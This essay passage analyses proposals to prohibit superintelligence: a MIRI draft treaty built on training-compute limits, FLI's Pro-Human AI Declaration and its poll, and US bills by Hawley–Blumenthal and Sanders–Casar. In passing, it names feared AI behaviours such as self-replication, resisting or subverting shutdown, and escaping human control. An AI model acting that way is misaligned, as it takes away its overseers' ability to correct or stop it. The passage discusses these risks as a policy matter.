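Tegmark expected skilled drafters to fill in the Statement's details later, and one group did so within weeks. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, released a full draft treaty in November 2025. In a shorter report on the treaty, which they presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), they quote the Statement's two conditions and set out to describe "what such a prohibition could look like in practice".

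In March 2026 FLI instead repeated the demand almost word for word in its Pro-Human AI Declaration, alongside many others.

### A limit on computing power

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Unlike the Statement's context paragraph, this definition does not require counting tasks, but no regulator could safely test whether a system meets it.

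Scher and colleagues therefore rely very little on the definition. Their main rules limit the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a developer may use in training. One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Under the treaty, a developer who exceeds the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. The drafters would prefer to limit what systems can do, but they say nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. They have in effect accepted Barak's point that dangerous and ordinary development look alike, and chosen to limit something inspectors can measure.

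| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited without a special exemption |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited without a special exemption |

Suppose a company has 1,600 H100s, a common type of Nvidia AI chip, and plans a training run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the limit. At the chips' full rated speed, the run would take 6.6 days. Before starting, the company would have to give the treaty's technical body its training code, access to its data and an estimate of the total computing power. It could use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to be on site, and either could refuse. During the run, the technical body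 could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause.

If the company instead planned to train for another day and a half, the run would reach 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the treaty would prohibit it, even though the two models would be almost identical. Any numerical limit has this drawback, and governments have accepted it before. Scher and colleagues cite a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A 151-kiloton bomb is hardly more powerful than a 149-kiloton one, but with a numerical limit the two governments did not have to agree on what made a bomb too destructive.

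The limit also applies to each run separately. The company could complete its legal run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP and then train the same model further in two rounds of 9 × 10²² FLOP each. The total would be 1.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although no single run would have broken a limit. The inspectors could refuse to approve the extra rounds, but then the outcome would depend on their judgement rather than on the numerical limits.

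### What the treaty would stop and what it would allow

The treaty would forbid anyone to train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, though neither comes close to outperforming all humans at essentially all tasks. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴.

This partly confirms Ball's prediction that an operational version of the Statement "would not feel nice to sign". Many signatories said they wanted better AI tools and objected only to superintelligence. Mowshowitz's narrow reading did not restrict ordinary AI development, whereas the treaty would stop most work on better general-purpose models. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up useful AI, end the United States' technological lead, impose costs on industry and create some openings for authoritarian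 abuse. They think the risk of such abuse is also greater in a race to superintelligence, which could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology.

People could keep using existing models, and developers could build narrow systems for purposes such as drug discovery or climate modelling. The technical body could exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, in some cases even above the 10²⁴ limit.

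The exemption for safety evaluations partly addresses Ball's circularity objection, because researchers could gather evidence while the prohibition was in force. But officials answering to two governments would decide who received an exemption, and Ball also distrusted such arrangements.

### How quickly the number would go out of date

Scher and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today, ten times the limit, would fit under the limit in a little over two years. A system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer have to report it.

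The treaty's rule on hardware would become outdated in the same way. It requires governments to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored buildings. To keep the same protection, they would have to lower that limit to fewer than two chips after two years and to less than one chip after three. Progress can also be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

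The treaty's first remedy would let the head of the technical body lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. The second would require governments to restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Governments could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

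The research rules bring back the vagueness that the FLOP limit was meant to avoid. They cover work that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) and exempt work on specific applications. Suppose a hospital researcher finds a way to train a tumour-detection program on half the usual data, and the method works just as well for chatbots. The discovery is both a medical application and a general advance. A division of the technical body would decide whether the researcher could publish it, and could later change its categories. The drafters concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

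A training limit also does little about models that already exist. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the models that existed then were not obviously capable enough to do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. By August 2026, Claude was leading part of Anthropic's AI research. A treaty signed now would therefore have to control what people use such models for, which the drafters say is much harder to verify than whether someone is training a new one.

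### Enforcement and the way out

The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, each with a veto. They would monitor the chips and run their own intelligence operations. The treaty would offer asylum to whistleblowers and cancel any contract that stopped them from reporting violations. These provisions address Barak's worry about secrecy far better than the Statement does.

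They have an obvious gap, though. Inspecting a suspected secret site would require the council's unanimous approval, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own spies. If it found a violation, it could turn to diplomacy and sanctions, and eventually to other ways of disrupting the project.

The council would control permission to train large models but would not own the models, so its power would be a weaker form of the government monopoly that Ball feared. The risk of a monopoly would grow when the restrictions ended, because one suggested condition for lifting them is a globally monitored development project.

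Two other suggested conditions are strong controls on misuse and a record, over several years, of solving AI alignment problems. World leaders could also require progress on unemployment and concentrated power. But Scher and colleagues do not list public consent, so the governments could end the prohibition without the "strong public buy-in" the Statement demands. Most of the groups Tegmark described, apart from the security officials, were relying on that condition.

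### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Hardin (2026) reports in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* that a coalition wrote *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. FLI published it on 4 March 2026. Teachers' and actors' unions and Christian organisations joined many of the Statement's signatories in supporting it. Only one of its 33 principles is about superintelligence. The table compares the wording of that principle with the 2025 sentence.

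| Part of the demand | Statement, October 2025 | Declaration, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What to forbid | "the development of superintelligence" | "Development of superintelligence" |
| How long | "not lifted before" | "until" |
| First condition | Broad scientific consensus that it "will be done safely and controllably" | Broad scientific consensus that it "can be done safely and controllably" |
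| Second condition | "strong public buy-in" | "strong public buy-in" |
| Description of superintelligence | In the context paragraph | None |
| What signatories endorse | The sentence itself | "the spirit" of the principles |

The weaker "can" leaves AI researchers with a question they are qualified to judge, but it also removes some protection against a careless company.

The Declaration does not define superintelligence, and its preamble has no description like the one in the Statement's context paragraph. Barak's complaint that the word is undefined therefore fits the Declaration better than the Statement, which he refused to sign.

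Endorsing only "the spirit" of the principles makes signing easier for people who dislike particular words. It also makes each signature weaker evidence of support for a prohibition, because a union might have signed mainly for the principles on jobs or on labelling AI-generated content. One organisation, the Project Liberty Institute, recorded its reservations in a note reproduced on Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026). It wrote that some provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration" before they become policy, but did not mention the superintelligence clause.

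Some of the other principles are easier to turn into rules:

- Powerful AI systems must have an off-switch that human operators can use promptly.
- Developers must not design systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.
- Highly autonomous systems need independent review before development if it is not obvious that people can control them.
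- Developers are legally liable for defects and inadequate safety controls, and executives responsible for catastrophic harm should face criminal penalties.

The rule against autonomous self-improvement covers the danger that Good described in 1965, and an inspector could check a system for that ability without deciding whether it was a superintelligence. The rule also has no end date, so it would remain even if scientists and the public both came to accept superintelligence and the clause on superintelligence lapsed.

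Review before development settles when a company would have to apply for approval, which Tegmark left open in his debate with Ball. FLI's chief executive has since been more explicit. In *Statement*, published on 24 September, Aguirre (2026) called on every country to require licences before both development and release, and to halt work on recursive self-improvement. He did not ask for a public veto, but companies would have to "guarantee" that their systems were safe and controllable, a stricter test than broad scientific consensus.

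The Declaration's demand for safety testing before release has less to do with superintelligence than it might appear. It compares chatbots to drugs and names harms such as suicidal thoughts and worsening mental illness. A chatbot could pass every test for these harms and still help its developer build an uncontrollable successor. The demand does address the concerns of Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed both texts and had used "superintelligence" to mean manipulative consumer products.

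### The Declaration's poll

FLI tested the principles in an online survey of 1,004 likely American voters on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) gives the full results. On the superintelligence clause, 45% strongly agreed, 24% somewhat agreed, 24% were not sure, 7% somewhat disagreed and 2% strongly disagreed. (The rounded figures add up to 102%.)

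FLI's headline figure of 69% is accurate, but the superintelligence clause had less support than any other principle in the section on human control. For example, 83% agreed that powerful AI needs a way for operators to shut it down. The superintelligence clause also had the highest share of unsure answers in that section, perhaps because the question did not explain what superintelligence was. FLI's October 2025 poll had given respondents a description.

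The pollsters also changed the second condition from "strong public buy-in" to "with strong public support". Support is a higher bar than buy-in. The new phrase is ambiguous, because it could describe the scientific consensus, the development of superintelligence or the prohibition. FLI leaves the phrase out of its list of highlights.

Before this question, respondents had chosen between the statements in each of six pairs. In the first pair, one statement was that AI should stay under human control with a dependable off-switch, and the other was that mandatory oversight would "slow progress and block useful systems". Respondents then rated the superintelligence clause without seeing an argument against it. Someone who wanted a permanent ban also had no clear way to say so, and might have chosen either "agree" or "disagree". The poll shows that the sentence appeals to most voters when they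 read it, but the result is weak evidence of what they would accept as law.

### Definitions before Congress

A definition of superintelligence was already before the US Senate three weeks before FLI released the Statement. Hawley and Blumenthal (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from a Republican and a Democrat, list three characteristics that a system must have, or could easily acquire through modification:

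- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It might be able to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control, posing "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

The third characteristic would cause trouble if Congress used this definition to put the Statement into law. A system would arguably no longer count as a superintelligence once scientists agreed that people could reliably control it. The prohibition would then not apply to it, making the first condition almost redundant.

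Hawley and Blumenthal avoid the problem because their bill does not ban superintelligence. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in government testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that refused. The computing threshold is a hundred times the limit in the draft treaty. The Energy Department would also propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation.

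A draft from Senator Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quotes the Statement in support of a different policy, a moratorium on building AI data centres. The bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (Sanders, 2026), followed on 25 March. A ban on construction is far easier to apply than a ban on superintelligence, since an inspector can see whether somebody is putting up a building. But it would also hold back ordinary AI services, and it would not stop anyone from training models in existing data centres.

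In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a direct ban on superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines it in two ways. A system qualifies if its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if developers could easily modify it to reach that level. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

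| Text | Required ability | Range of tasks | Other test | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement's context paragraph | Significantly outperform all humans | Essentially all | None | Prohibition until two conditions are met |
| Scher and colleagues | Superhuman | Not specified | Could destroy humanity | Prohibition, mainly through a limit on computing power |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Match or exceed humans | Most | Autonomy and possible escape from control, both required | Testing and study |
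| Sanders and Casar | Match or exceed humans | A broad range | Could disempower humanity, as an alternative | Permanent ban |

The Sanders–Casar definition is much wider than FLI's. "Match" covers systems that are only as good as people, "a broad range" may be far fewer than most tasks, and the summary does not specify which people to compare them with, so ordinary AGI would qualify. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the model might count as AGI. If he was right, the bill would ban a product already on sale, and the new federal agency would supervise its destruction. OpenAI could reply that leading models still fail at ordinary office work, but a court might find that they match people over a broad range of other tasks.

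This supports Ball's warning that a legislature would define superintelligence too broadly. It does not show that every legislature must do so, since the sponsors could have copied the stricter wording in the Statement's context paragraph.

Their own descriptions of the bill also vary. The 3 September announcement from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". It says the bill would also ban systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands, whereas the summary says the agency would supervise the removal of those abilities. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, likewise writes "exceeds" instead of "match or exceed". That difference in wording determines whether the ban would cover a system that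 only equals a human, and a person who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

The bill drops both of the Statement's conditions, so scientific agreement and public support would not end the ban unless Congress also changed the law. The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new department had written safety rules. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, but several employees of AI companies endorsed it. One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that a ban on developing superintelligence would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", although the bill's ban is permanent.
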